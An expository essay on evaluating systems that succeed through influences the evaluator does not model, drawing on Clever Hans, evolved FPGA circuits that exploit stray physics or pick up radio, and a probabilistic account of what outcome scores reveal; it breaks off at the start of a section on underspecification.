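# Evaluating systems whose mechanisms use channels the evaluator does not model

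## What is a channel that the evaluator does not model?

A channel that the evaluator does not model is an influence that helps a system produce its results but is missing from the evaluator's account of how the system works. It could be a physical effect in the hardware, a trace in the data or a detail of the test room. Every evaluator's account is incomplete, whether the system is an animal, a circuit or an AI model. When a system passes a test by using such a channel, the result is real but the evaluator explains it wrongly. One of the best-documented early cases, from before computers, is the horse Clever Hans.

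### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten was showing his horse Hans, free of charge, in a courtyard in northern Berlin. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot. He added fractions, gave calendar dates, spelled words using a numbered table of letters and identified musical notes. Von Osten had spent four years teaching him, rewarding him with bread and carrots. Many people suspected fraud, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and professional animal trainers had looked for a signal and found none.

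In September thirteen men met to examine von Osten's horse, Hans, among them a circus manager, a zoo director, a physiologist and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Their statement, which Oskar Pfungst reprinted in *Clever Hans* (1911), addressed the narrow question of whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while the circus manager watched his behaviour as a whole, and none of them saw any signals. They ruled out tricks, and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They took no position on whether Hans could think and asked for a proper investigation, but many readers concluded that they had certified a thinking horse.

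They had also tried one very good test, but made a small mistake in running it. A helper gave Hans a number while von Osten was away, then left. Von Osten came back and asked Hans to do a calculation with the number, which von Osten had not heard. In most of the five trials, Hans tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst thought that some of the bystanders may still have had the number in mind, and that Hans was responding to one of them.

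Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf at Berlin's Psychological Institute, ran the experiments that followed in October and November. He compared questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. For the second kind, he held up number cards that only Hans could see. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known both. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame a run of failures on a tired or sulky horse.

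| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody present knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% correct (42 trials) | 8% correct (49 trials) |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 100% correct (14 trials) | 0% correct (12 trials) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 correct | 3 of 31 correct |

Von Osten already knew that Hans did badly with ignorant questioners, and he thought the horse noticed the ignorance and lost respect for the person. The figures in the table don't refute this on their own, but the next experiment is much stronger evidence against it. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and asked him to tap numbers that the questioner knew. When the questioner was certainly out of sight, Hans got 2 of 35 right, or 6%. When the questioner stepped into view, with the blinders still on, he got 89% of 56 right. So Hans needed to see the questioner,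 and neither the questioner's ignorance nor the discomfort of the blinders can explain his failures here.

Another 11 trials were marked "undecided" because Hans strained so hard to look round the blinders that nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials were undecided, and Hans got 72% of those right, compared with 24% when he certainly could not see. Anyone who counted the undecided trials as "could not see", as von Osten did, would have found Hans right about half the time with his sight supposedly blocked, and would have concluded that he did not need to see.

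Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's tension eased, his head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were making these movements. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse with 25 people. All but two made the same sort of movement, seldom by as much as a millimetre.

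The evidence that the jerk came before the stop was uneven. Two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner's head and the horse's hoof separately. The head clearly moved first for two of the questioners. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, only three of six series showed the head moving first in more than half the trials. Pfungst settled the matter by making the movements deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

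### The terms

A *channel* is any route by which one thing can influence another. Examples include the line of sight from the questioner's head to the horse's eye, a wire, heat, an electromagnetic field, a statistical trace in a dataset, and whatever an earlier program left in a computer's memory. The *evaluator's model* is the set of variables and influences that the people testing a system take into account. Von Osten's model included the question, the horse's very sharp hearing and its reasoning, but not his own head. An *unmodelled channel* affects the system's behaviour but is absent from the evaluator's model.

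The *mechanism* is the causal process by which a system turns its inputs into its outputs. Von Osten believed the mechanism was arithmetic, but his horse was responding to the questioner's posture. Either mechanism would have produced the same taps in ordinary exhibitions, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer.

*Outcome-based evaluation* judges a system only by measured results, such as a score or a pass rate. By that standard Hans was excellent, at least for as long as the people asking the questions knew the answers. *Human-judged evaluation* judges a system by what people conclude from the observations or explanations shown to them, and this was the method of the September commission. Its members were careful and well chosen, and the movement was simply too small for them to notice. Knowing about it didn't help much either: Stumpf, in his introduction to Pfungst's book,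 describes later spectators who had learned what to look for and still went home insisting that there was nothing in it. (The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which concerns AI systems that may represent facts their human judges cannot see, puts the judges in a similar position.)

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one condition, with the others held fixed, to see what depends on it. Pfungst used two main interventions. The first was to ask Hans a question that nobody could answer. This cut off the information at its source, so it would have stopped Hans from answering correctly whether the answer normally reached him by sight, sound or smell, and Pfungst did not need to know which. The second was to put blinders on Hans, which blocked only sight and so could show whether he relied on it.

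Cutting off the source works only if the experimenter knows all the sources. In one series, Pfungst asked Hans for the weekday of various dates, believing that nobody present knew the answers, and Hans got 4 of 14 right. But the horse's keeper was standing there and knew those four. Hans failed on more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out.

### Three ways to be wrong about a channel

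The answer to the Hans case was at least partly foreseeable, though people often tell the story as if it weren't. This matters because evaluators can be wrong about a channel in ways that call for quite different remedies.

Sometimes (a) the evaluator models the channel but misjudges its strength. Stumpf made this mistake with Hans. He knew that thoughts come with small involuntary movements of the body, and that stage "thought-readers" exploit them. But he could not believe that a horse would perceive movements that a circus manager had missed, especially since supposed experts had told him that horses see poorly. If there was an involuntary signal, he expected it to be a faint whisper through the nose. A channel that the evaluator has considered and dismissed is not strictly unmodelled, but treating its strength as zero leads to the same conclusion as forgetting it. The remedy is to measure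 how small a movement the horse can detect.

Alternatively, (b) the channel is of a known kind, but the evaluator left it out of this particular evaluation. For example, *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a result by Liu and colleagues on detecting Alzheimer's disease from recordings of speech. They classified recordings from the Pitt corpus, a widely cited collection, with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent segments, probably because recording conditions differed between patients and healthy speakers. Microphones and rooms commonly leave traces in recordings, but an evaluator who scored the software on whole recordings and considered only speech would have concluded that it detected signs of the disease in speech.

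Some experimenters still overlook the channel that the horse Clever Hans used, which was cues from the people around him. Animal researchers have known about it for more than a century, and *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* mentions apparatus they designed to minimise contact between experimenter and animal. Yet Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many papers were passing peer review without proper controls for cueing. He had just reviewed a paper in which the experimenter set out the choices, watched the animal choose and then recorded the result. An individual experimenter can leave out a channel that the field knows about, and a checklist helps prevent this if the experimenter uses it.

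The hardest situation is (c), in which the evaluator has no concept of the channel at all. Suppose Hans had kept answering correctly with his eyes covered, his ears blocked and every other familiar sense shut off, because he had a sense that no biologist of 1904 had described. Pfungst allowed for this: he planned to eliminate sight, then hearing, then smell and the skin senses, and the last entry on his list was some "still unknown sense". But nobody can build a blinder for a sense without some idea of what it responds to. The Berliners proposed thought-waves, magnetic influence and N-rays, a supposed radiation that was briefly famous at the time, but people can name a channel without knowing what would block it.

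Real examples of (c) are hard to give because an evaluator who can describe the channel already has the concept. She can offer only invented examples, like the one above, or past cases in which someone else lacked the concept. The circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in the 1990s looks like a candidate, though it may belong under (b) instead because it used known physics in a surprising way.

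Some tests are still useful in situation (c). In the invented case, Hans would still have failed whenever nobody knew the answer, because there would have been no information for any route to carry. Pfungst would have learned that the horse depended on the people around it, but not how, and he could not have said which other conditions would make it fail.

### Why reliance matters when the results are good

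A system that relies on an unmodelled channel can keep performing well as long as the conditions don't change. Hans was right 98% of the time on number cards when the questioner knew the answers, so the mechanism made no practical difference to a visitor who wanted a good show in that courtyard.

The evaluator doesn't know which conditions have to stay the same. Hans responded accurately to a questioner up to three and a half metres away. Over the next half metre his correct answers fell by 60 to 70%, and beyond four and a half metres he got nothing right. He also became less accurate towards evening. Distance and fading light don't affect the sum of 3 and 4, so someone who believed Hans was doing arithmetic had no reason to worry about either. Von Osten carried out most of the distance trials himself, believing that they tested Hans's hearing.

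Hans failed worst on questions whose answers the questioner did not know, and those are the questions people mainly use a calculator for.

AI systems show a similar pattern. *Model Science* (2025) concludes from several cases that AI models perform worse than first reported when validated against a specific context of use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a series of studies as evidence that models relying on the wrong cue are common in safety-critical medical tasks. In such a task, a change of hospital or scanner could have the same effect as the extra half metre.

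A second reason to care, even if performance never dropped, is that people build arguments on the absence of a channel. In August 1904 a General Zobel wrote in a Berlin newspaper that von Osten had covered the horse's right eye, so that Hans could not see his instructor, and that Hans had still answered correctly. If Hans really could not see him, this would have been strong evidence against visual signals. Pfungst traced the claim to a sort of bolster strapped to the side of the horse's head, which had given unreliable results in his own trials too. Hans did answer correctly, but he could probably still see his instructor.

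An engineer might argue that a program cannot send data out of a machine because the machine has no network connection. Safety arguments about computers often take this form. The argument holds only if no other route can carry the data, and the program's good performance at its assigned task is not evidence either way. But evidence that the program already depends on something outside the engineer's model means that at least one route she did not list is open, so she should trust the rest of her list less.

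## How did evolved circuits come to use physics outside the design model, and how was this found?

Engineers usually design a digital circuit as if its parts were perfect switches. In this model, each part, called a logic gate, takes in ones and zeros and outputs a one or a zero, and gates affect each other only through the wires in the diagram. Real gates are small groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. They also warm up and slightly disturb their neighbours. Design rules keep these effects too small to matter, so the diagram is normally a good model of the circuit.

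In the 1990s some researchers began to produce circuits by artificial evolution instead. A computer generates random designs, scores each one, and makes new designs by copying the better ones with random changes. If it scores each design by running it on a real chip and measuring the output, the process can select for any physical effect that raises the score, whether or not the resulting circuit fits the diagram.

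### The tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented the best-known experiment of this kind in 1996, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a field programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose gates and connections a computer can rearrange by writing to the chip's memory. The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell held one small logic unit and could connect to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits, the "genotype", specified the whole circuit, with 18 bits for each cell.

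The circuit had to tell apart 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or a resistor and capacitor, to time the wave against, but Thompson provided neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, up to five orders of magnitude more slowly. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the task.

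The experiment started with 50 random bit strings. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, while an analogue integrator added up the chip's output voltage during each tone. The program copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two parents together, and made an average of 2.7 random bit changes per string.

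If *i* is the integrator's reading at the end of a tone, then, apart from a constant scale factor, the score was:

fitness = | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz tones) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz tones) |

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which are nearly equal, correct for a flaw in the measuring equipment. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that merely connected its input to its output got a small positive score. When Thompson set both constants to 1, evolution got stuck on these useless circuits, so he measured the effect and chose constants that gave them a score of zero. He also reset the chip before each test to clear anything left over from the previous circuit, and shuffled the tones every time so that no circuit could do well by following a fixed rhythm.

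So Thompson was careful about channels that would have made the task trivial. But the formula depends only on the average output voltage during each tone. Two circuits with the same averages get the same score, whatever their cells are doing. (How much anyone can infer from scores in general is a question for the next section.)

Thompson photographed the best circuit's output at various stages and described how it changed:

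| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steadily high | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with a strange waveform | Mostly low, with a strange waveform |
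| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low, apart from rare spikes | High, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steadily low | Steadily high |

By generation 220, the gates already showed signs of not working as gates. The output carried a ripple faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, at a voltage slightly below the normal level for a 1. Thompson ran the experiment to generation 5,000 without seeing any further change, and took that generation's best circuit as the final one. At five seconds a test, the whole run took two to three weeks.

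The circuit's behaviour developed in a less orderly way than *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account from Damn Interesting, suggests when it describes each breeding cycle as nudging the population closer to the ideal. The neat response to the 1 kHz tone at generation 1,100 had gone by generation 1,400. Later the high and low outputs swapped, which did not lower the score because the formula takes an absolute value. The chip held one circuit at a time, and the rest of the population existed only as strings on the desktop computer, whereas the article pictures the candidates bumping together inside the chip.

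### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson could not tell from the output which of the 100 cells were responsible for it. He first traced every path through the wires and logic units that ended at the output. He included paths through cells whose logic should have ignored the signal, because nobody knew how gates behave in feedback loops without a clock. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path, so according to the diagram, the other half could not affect the output.

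He then clamped cells, holding each cell's logic output at a constant 0 or 1. A program clamped a randomly chosen cell and tested the circuit for longer than during evolution. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp on. It then repeated this with other cells, building up the largest set it could clamp without lowering the score.

Some cells in the top-left corner each contributed so little that the program could not detect the loss from clamping one of them, but clamping them all made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson tested these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a clamp had introduced a rare spike.

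Thirty-two cells remained. Some had no path to the output, but the circuit still got worse when Thompson clamped them. The most important of these was at the bottom right. Clamping its logic unit severely disrupted the circuit, although nothing received that unit's output. Clamping another of these cells, in the top-left corner, did much less, causing either stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed.

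Some influence was therefore passing between cells without using the wires. Thompson thought it was probably very local and suggested it might come from the shared power-supply wiring or from electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components. His paper contains no test of either.

Thompson reports that the circuit used 32 cells. He fixed the outputs of the grey cells but did not cut their power, and the bottom-right cell was not completely disconnected, because two live connections ran through it on their way elsewhere. He suggested two explanations, one of them a subtle electromagnetic effect. People often get these details wrong. In one widely quoted version, the circuit has 37 gates, five of them completely disconnected, and it stops working if someone removes their power. The electromagnetic effect appears there as the apparent explanation, without Thompson's other suggestion.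 Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, complain that such accounts circulate mainly as cautionary tales and amusing anecdotes, which would help explain how the details changed.

### How the circuit kept time

The circuit's ability to measure the length of a wave without a clock is much harder to explain than the grey cells, which get most of the attention. Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published an analysis of this ability in 1999.

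They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate. The resulting diagram contained feedback loops that break the rules of digital design, so it was unlikely to capture everything, but they could still use it to predict some of the circuit's behavior. When the input goes high, it breaks the loops in most of the circuit, and the gates there should settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. The one remaining loop includes the output, which they could observe directly and which also stayed constant while the input was high.

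Next they tried single pulses in place of continuous tones. The circuit had never received these during evolution, but it responded correctly, giving a high output after a short pulse (50 microseconds) and a low output after a long one (500 microseconds). Its output settled within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. So the circuit apparently went still almost as soon as a pulse began, stayed still for thousands of times longer than its gates take to switch, and then gave an output that depended on the pulse's length.

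Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals out to a pin, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity. They worried that pulses too short to show up at the pin might be circulating, so they built a detector out of two of the chip's own cells, and detected none.

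They then tried to reproduce the circuit in simulation, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones, even when they varied the time delays and the stray capacitances (small, unintended stores of charge between any neighbouring conductors). A version built from separate small chips also failed. The circuit evidently depended on some property of the original chip that both copies lacked.

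They also found the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all and compared it with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had the same logic diagram, so an engineer checking them gate by gate would have judged them equivalent. They differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that its logic did not use.

The researchers' best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, leaving one part of the circuit in a slightly different state when the pulse ends. They had ruled out several alternatives, including circulating signals and the chip heating itself, but did not claim to have identified the cause. They understood the later stages much better, and could simulate how the rest of the circuit turned a small initial difference into a clean output.

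This also gave them a fairly good explanation of the grey cells. They all lie on or right next to the paths that carry signals from the timing part to the rest of the circuit, where small delays matter a lot. Changing those delays in the simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the grey cells on the chip. So the cells that made the circuit famous probably just make fine adjustments, and the core of the timing mechanism remains unexplained.

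Thompson and Layzell's analysis was useful even though it did not identify the timing mechanism. A half-second test cannot rule out that a circuit will work for a month and then change its behaviour. But they had shown that every high half of the input wave returns the circuit to the same logic state, so problems are very unlikely to build up slowly.

The circuit doesn't fit neatly into the earlier distinction between a familiar channel that the evaluator left out and a channel for which she has no concept. Thompson and Layzell had the concept of stray capacitance, and it was first on their list of possible causes, but they couldn't find the capacitance or confirm that it was responsible.

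### Heat, other regions and other chips

The circuit's only reference for time was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at 31.2 °C, give or take five degrees. At that temperature the circuit had plenty of margin, outputting a steady 5 volts for any wave above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz.

Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Heating and cooling shifted the range of frequencies over which the output changed. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone fell to 0 volts at 43.0 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5 °C. These failures were mild, and both temperatures were outside the ten-degree range that the population had experienced. The circuit worked perfectly within that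 range.

Thompson suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, since no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. To investigate, he loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population immediately came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, and another one worked perfectly.

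In *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, Gordon and Bentley describe the design as not portable, even to another area of the chip. A 7% loss seems too small for that description, at least if doing the task matters more than doing it perfectly. The 1999 analysis reports that performance got worse on a nominally identical chip, but not by how much.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once. The chips would come from different batches, and he would hold them at different temperatures and vary their supply voltages. Each circuit's score would depend on how well it worked on all of them. He hoped that a circuit could then succeed only by using properties the chips shared, though he warned that the approach was not certain to work.

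He later tried a smaller version. According to Gordon and Bentley, he listed the conditions that affected the circuit, including temperature, power supply, packaging, electronic surroundings and position on the chip. He then continued evolving the old population on five chips held at the limits of those conditions. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and it doesn't guarantee robustness under conditions between or beyond those limits.

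This remedy covers more than the listed conditions. Two chips from different batches differ in every physical property that varies in manufacturing, including properties nobody has named. If a circuit works on both, it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of either, and the experimenter doesn't need to know what the quirks are. But the method can't expose reliance on anything all the chips share, such as the radio signals that reach five chips in the same room.

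Another group evolved circuits on an array of transistors and required them to work in several areas of it. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a plan to let circuits redesign themselves during operation, for electronics that must survive temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C in space. These circuits would still depend on conditions, but would adapt to them.

Researchers could not easily repeat Thompson's work because the manufacturer discontinued his chip and FPGA makers stopped publishing the format of their configuration files. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a modern chip whose file format other people had reverse-engineered. They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. An evolved circuit could come to depend on this sort of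 manufacturing variation.

The researchers evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. When they put it in a refrigerator at 7 °C, it gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. In both cases it behaved normally again once it was back at its usual temperature.

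These failures are much more severe than Thompson's. But the two experiments used different chips, tasks and scoring rules, and Whitley and colleagues ran only 100 generations, so neither result should be treated as typical. Whitley and colleagues were still working on repeating the tone discriminator experiment when they published.

### The evolved radio

Thompson had wanted evolution to use the physical properties of the chip. Layzell's experiments with oscillators showed that an evolved circuit can also use physical effects from the room around it.

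Layzell had built a board for this kind of work that connected ordinary components through a grid of programmable switches. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) presents it partly as a response to the difficulty of analysing FPGAs, where test equipment can reach only a small region of the chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors.

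A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are awkward to put on a chip, so Layzell left capacitors out. But a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and in early attempts, where he rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for the strength of the output as well, even if the output was just noise. The score was:

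fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the amplitude of the output, *f* is its frequency and *k* is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so a steadier frequency scores higher. The computer took only 20 samples over two milliseconds. Below 60 Hz the second term was dropped and only the amplitude counted.

Layzell chose the 60 Hz cut-off to stop circuits getting credit for mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in Britain. So he knew that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings, and he blocked the obvious one. The laboratory had other signals that the formula did not exclude.

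Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to get a good score, and the reward for amplitude had favoured amplifiers.

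These circuits picked up radio signals using the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial. The tracks led to an open programmable switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal could affect the circuit. Neither the tracks nor the open switch was supposed to do anything. The experimenters confirmed the sensitivity by moving a hand towards the circuit. The output voltage rose, stayed up while the person remained there, and fell if they touched an earth connection.

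The hand test is good evidence that the circuits responded to electrical influences through the air, but weaker evidence that the computers were the source. Bird and Layzell don't report switching the computers off to see what happened, and they word the explanation cautiously ("it seems"). It is very plausible, but retellings usually leave out the caution and the ten runs that did what Layzell had asked for.

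Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had developed its own sensors in this way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate, where thin iron threads grew along the paths of strongest current. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, without specifying what the threads should look like. He could train a dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, because vibration affected how the threads grew. He also grew a system that detected magnetism.

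Pask's dish and Layzell's board were both physical devices in a real environment. Their parts had no fixed roles and were sensitive to many influences. Bird and Layzell propose these as the conditions for a device to develop a new kind of sensor. These conditions are also a rough sign that an evaluator's list of the system's inputs may be too short.

### Hardware and simulation

According to Bird and Layzell, the radio could not have evolved in a simulation. A simulation's programmer has to specify how each part of the environment affects the circuit, and includes only the parts that seem relevant. A simulated circuit can't receive radio waves unless the programmer has included them.

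Evolving a circuit in simulation prevents it from using physical effects that the evaluator left out of her model, because it can use only the influences programmed into the simulator. But it may then rely on effects that exist only in the model. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Koza and colleagues, who evolved many circuits in a standard simulator and then could not build them, because the circuits relied on behaviour that the simulator allows and real components do not, such as extremely high currents. The simulator also assumed a temperature of exactly 27 °C, so nothing in the process favoured circuits that would work at 35 °C.

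Another option is to forbid the kinds of design that cause the problem. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Japan banned feedback from their evolved circuits, which kept the circuits from relying on the exact timing of the gates, so that they would behave the same in simulation and on the chip. But with this restriction, evolution can no longer find anything like Thompson's circuit, which used far fewer components than a conventional design would probably need.

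Stoica and colleagues had found that circuits evolved on hardware sometimes failed in simulation, so in each generation they tested some circuits on the hardware and others in the simulator. This favours circuits that work in both. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two. An evaluator could use that version to detect unmodelled effects, because a circuit that works on hardware but fails in an accurate simulation probably depends on something the simulation leaves out. Thompson and Layzell learned from such a comparison that the tone discriminator needed more than its logic and expected delays, though the comparison did not identify the missing property.

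The detector can also miss things or give false alarms. Layzell's genuine oscillators also failed in simulation, even after he added all the stray capacitance he expected the real circuit to have. As far as anyone could tell, they weren't receiving radio signals. The programmable switches almost certainly played a part, but he could not probe inside them.

### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

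In some of Layzell's earlier experiments, the circuit worked only while he was measuring it with an oscilloscope. The oscilloscope provided a path to 0 volts through its internal resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuit had evolved to use that path. Layzell checked this explanation by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked. He could add the missing influence to the model because he had identified it.

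Another group of oscillators ran well but stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, so they seemed to depend on the iron. The laboratory had good power supplies and mains filters, so the disturbance that reached the circuit must have been tiny.

That turned out to be wrong. When the experimenters loaded the same circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if they changed the order in which they set the programmable switches. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a charge left by the original switching sequence. On this account, disconnecting the iron had disturbed a state that the circuit could not restore by itself.

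No one could have learned any of this from the scores, because the circuits were scored with the oscilloscope plugged in and the switches set in the usual order. Thompson's circuits had likewise produced output that looked perfect for about 900 generations before he began clamping the final circuit's cells.

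## What can a score on outcomes reveal about the mechanism behind it?

Running more of the same tests would not have shown Layzell that a circuit needed his oscilloscope. Anyone who judges a system only by its results faces this problem, and we can use some notation to show when further testing can solve it.

### Two mechanisms with the same scores

Write the system's output as

*Y* = *f*(*X*, *U*)

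Here *X* is everything the evaluator varies from one test to the next, such as the tone or the question. *U* is a condition that may affect the output but is missing from her model, and *f* is the mechanism. Suppose *U* has the value *u*₀ throughout testing, and compare two possible mechanisms:

*f*₁(*X*, *U*) = *g*(*X*)

*f*₂(*X*, *U*) = *g*(*X*) if *U* = *u*₀, and something else otherwise

The function *g* gives the right answers. The mechanism *f*₁ ignores *U* and *f*₂ relies on it, but they produce identical outputs in every test. A test result shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Here every result is as likely under *f*₁ as under *f*₂, so the evaluator's odds between them should stay the same, however many tests she runs and however she chooses *X*.

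This can happen even when *U* varies, provided *U* stays within the range that *f*₂ tolerates, as the temperature did while Thompson's circuit was evolving.

Now suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system relies on *U*. Assume that a reliant system fails whenever *U* is out of range, and that the system otherwise always passes. If *L* is the probability that a reliant system would have passed all the tests, then after a clean run of passes:

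probability of reliance = 0.1 × *L* / (0.1 × *L* + 0.9)

| What *U* does during testing | Tests passed | *L* | Probability of reliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in range | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Drifts out of range at random, in one test in 1,000 on average | 1,000 | 0.37 | About 4% |
| The evaluator pushes it out of range, at random, in half the tests | 10 | 0.001 | About 0.01% |

It would take about 6,900 passes with occasional drift to learn as much as the evaluator learns from ten passes with deliberate changes.

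The 10% is invented, and the calculation treats the tests as independent. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how *U* behaves, even though her model doesn't include that condition. In practice she can't tell whether the first or second row of the table applies. If she assumes some drift and there was none, she will lower her figure from 10% to 4% without evidence.

A system can also rely on *U* only partly. Thompson's circuit performed only slightly worse when moved to another part of the chip, and a short test could miss a smaller loss. A system might also use *U* when it can and fall back on another method when it can't. It would then pass every test in the third row, and the evaluator could fairly conclude that its results don't depend on *U*, but not that it never uses *U*.

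### What a failure shows

Real systems also fail for ordinary reasons. If pushing *U* out of range always makes a system that relies on it fail, and systems that don't rely on it still fail 5% of such tests, then a single failure raises the probability of reliance from 10% to 69%. This is strong evidence for one test, but it is evidence that the system relies on something the evaluator changed, which may not be what she thinks she changed. For example, the oscillators that stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron turned out to depend on how the experimenters had set the switches.

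Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a general reason why failures are hard to trace. If an evaluator can't tell two situations apart, she must draw the same conclusions about both from what she perceives. Without a reading of *U*, she can see that some tests failed, but she can't sort the failures by the value of *U*. Mahran also proves that an extra monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it tells apart situations that no existing monitor does. In Thompson's laboratory, a thermometer would have met this condition, but a second voltmeter on the same pin would not.

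Mahran's theory mainly concerns whether tests can show that an AI system is unable to tell certain inputs apart. It leaves out the "medium", meaning anything outside the control of both the evaluator and the system that acts on a message between them. A microphone that leaves a trace in a recording is a medium, so anyone applying the theorems to the Alzheimer's recordings would first have to extend the theory.

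### Disturbing everything at once

An evaluator who doesn't know what *U* is can still change many things at once and hope that *U* is among them. She can move the system to another building, run it on hardware from another factory, have strangers operate it and repeat the tests in winter. Thompson's plan to evolve circuits on ten varied chips relied on this idea.

This helps only if the disturbance affects *U*. If it doesn't, repeating the test won't help. In the 10% example, suppose there is a 50% chance that moving the system around affects *U* at all, and that if it does, it pushes *U* out of range in half the tests. The probability of reliance is about 5.3% after ten passes and still about 5.3% after ten thousand, because nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the disturbance never affected *U*. The evaluator would do better to add a different disturbance. If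 that one has its own, independent 50% chance of affecting *U*, enough passes under both bring the probability down to about 2.7%.

Combinations of conditions are harder to cover, and Thompson pointed out that he could not expose his circuits to all of them. Twenty conditions with two settings each have more than a million combinations. Setting all 20 at random for each test is reasonable, because any particular pair of settings then comes up in a quarter of the tests. But a failure that requires ten particular settings at once would come up in only one test in 1,024.

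A crude disturbance can also break a working mechanism. If the evaluator heats a circuit until it fails, she may learn only that circuits fail at high temperatures.

The evaluator doesn't always need to identify the channel, but she needs some reason to think that her disturbances affect it. As with Thompson's chips, those disturbances can't affect anything that stays the same under all the conditions she tests.

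### Underspecification

A known version of this problem arises in training machine-learning models. Developers usually test a trained model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

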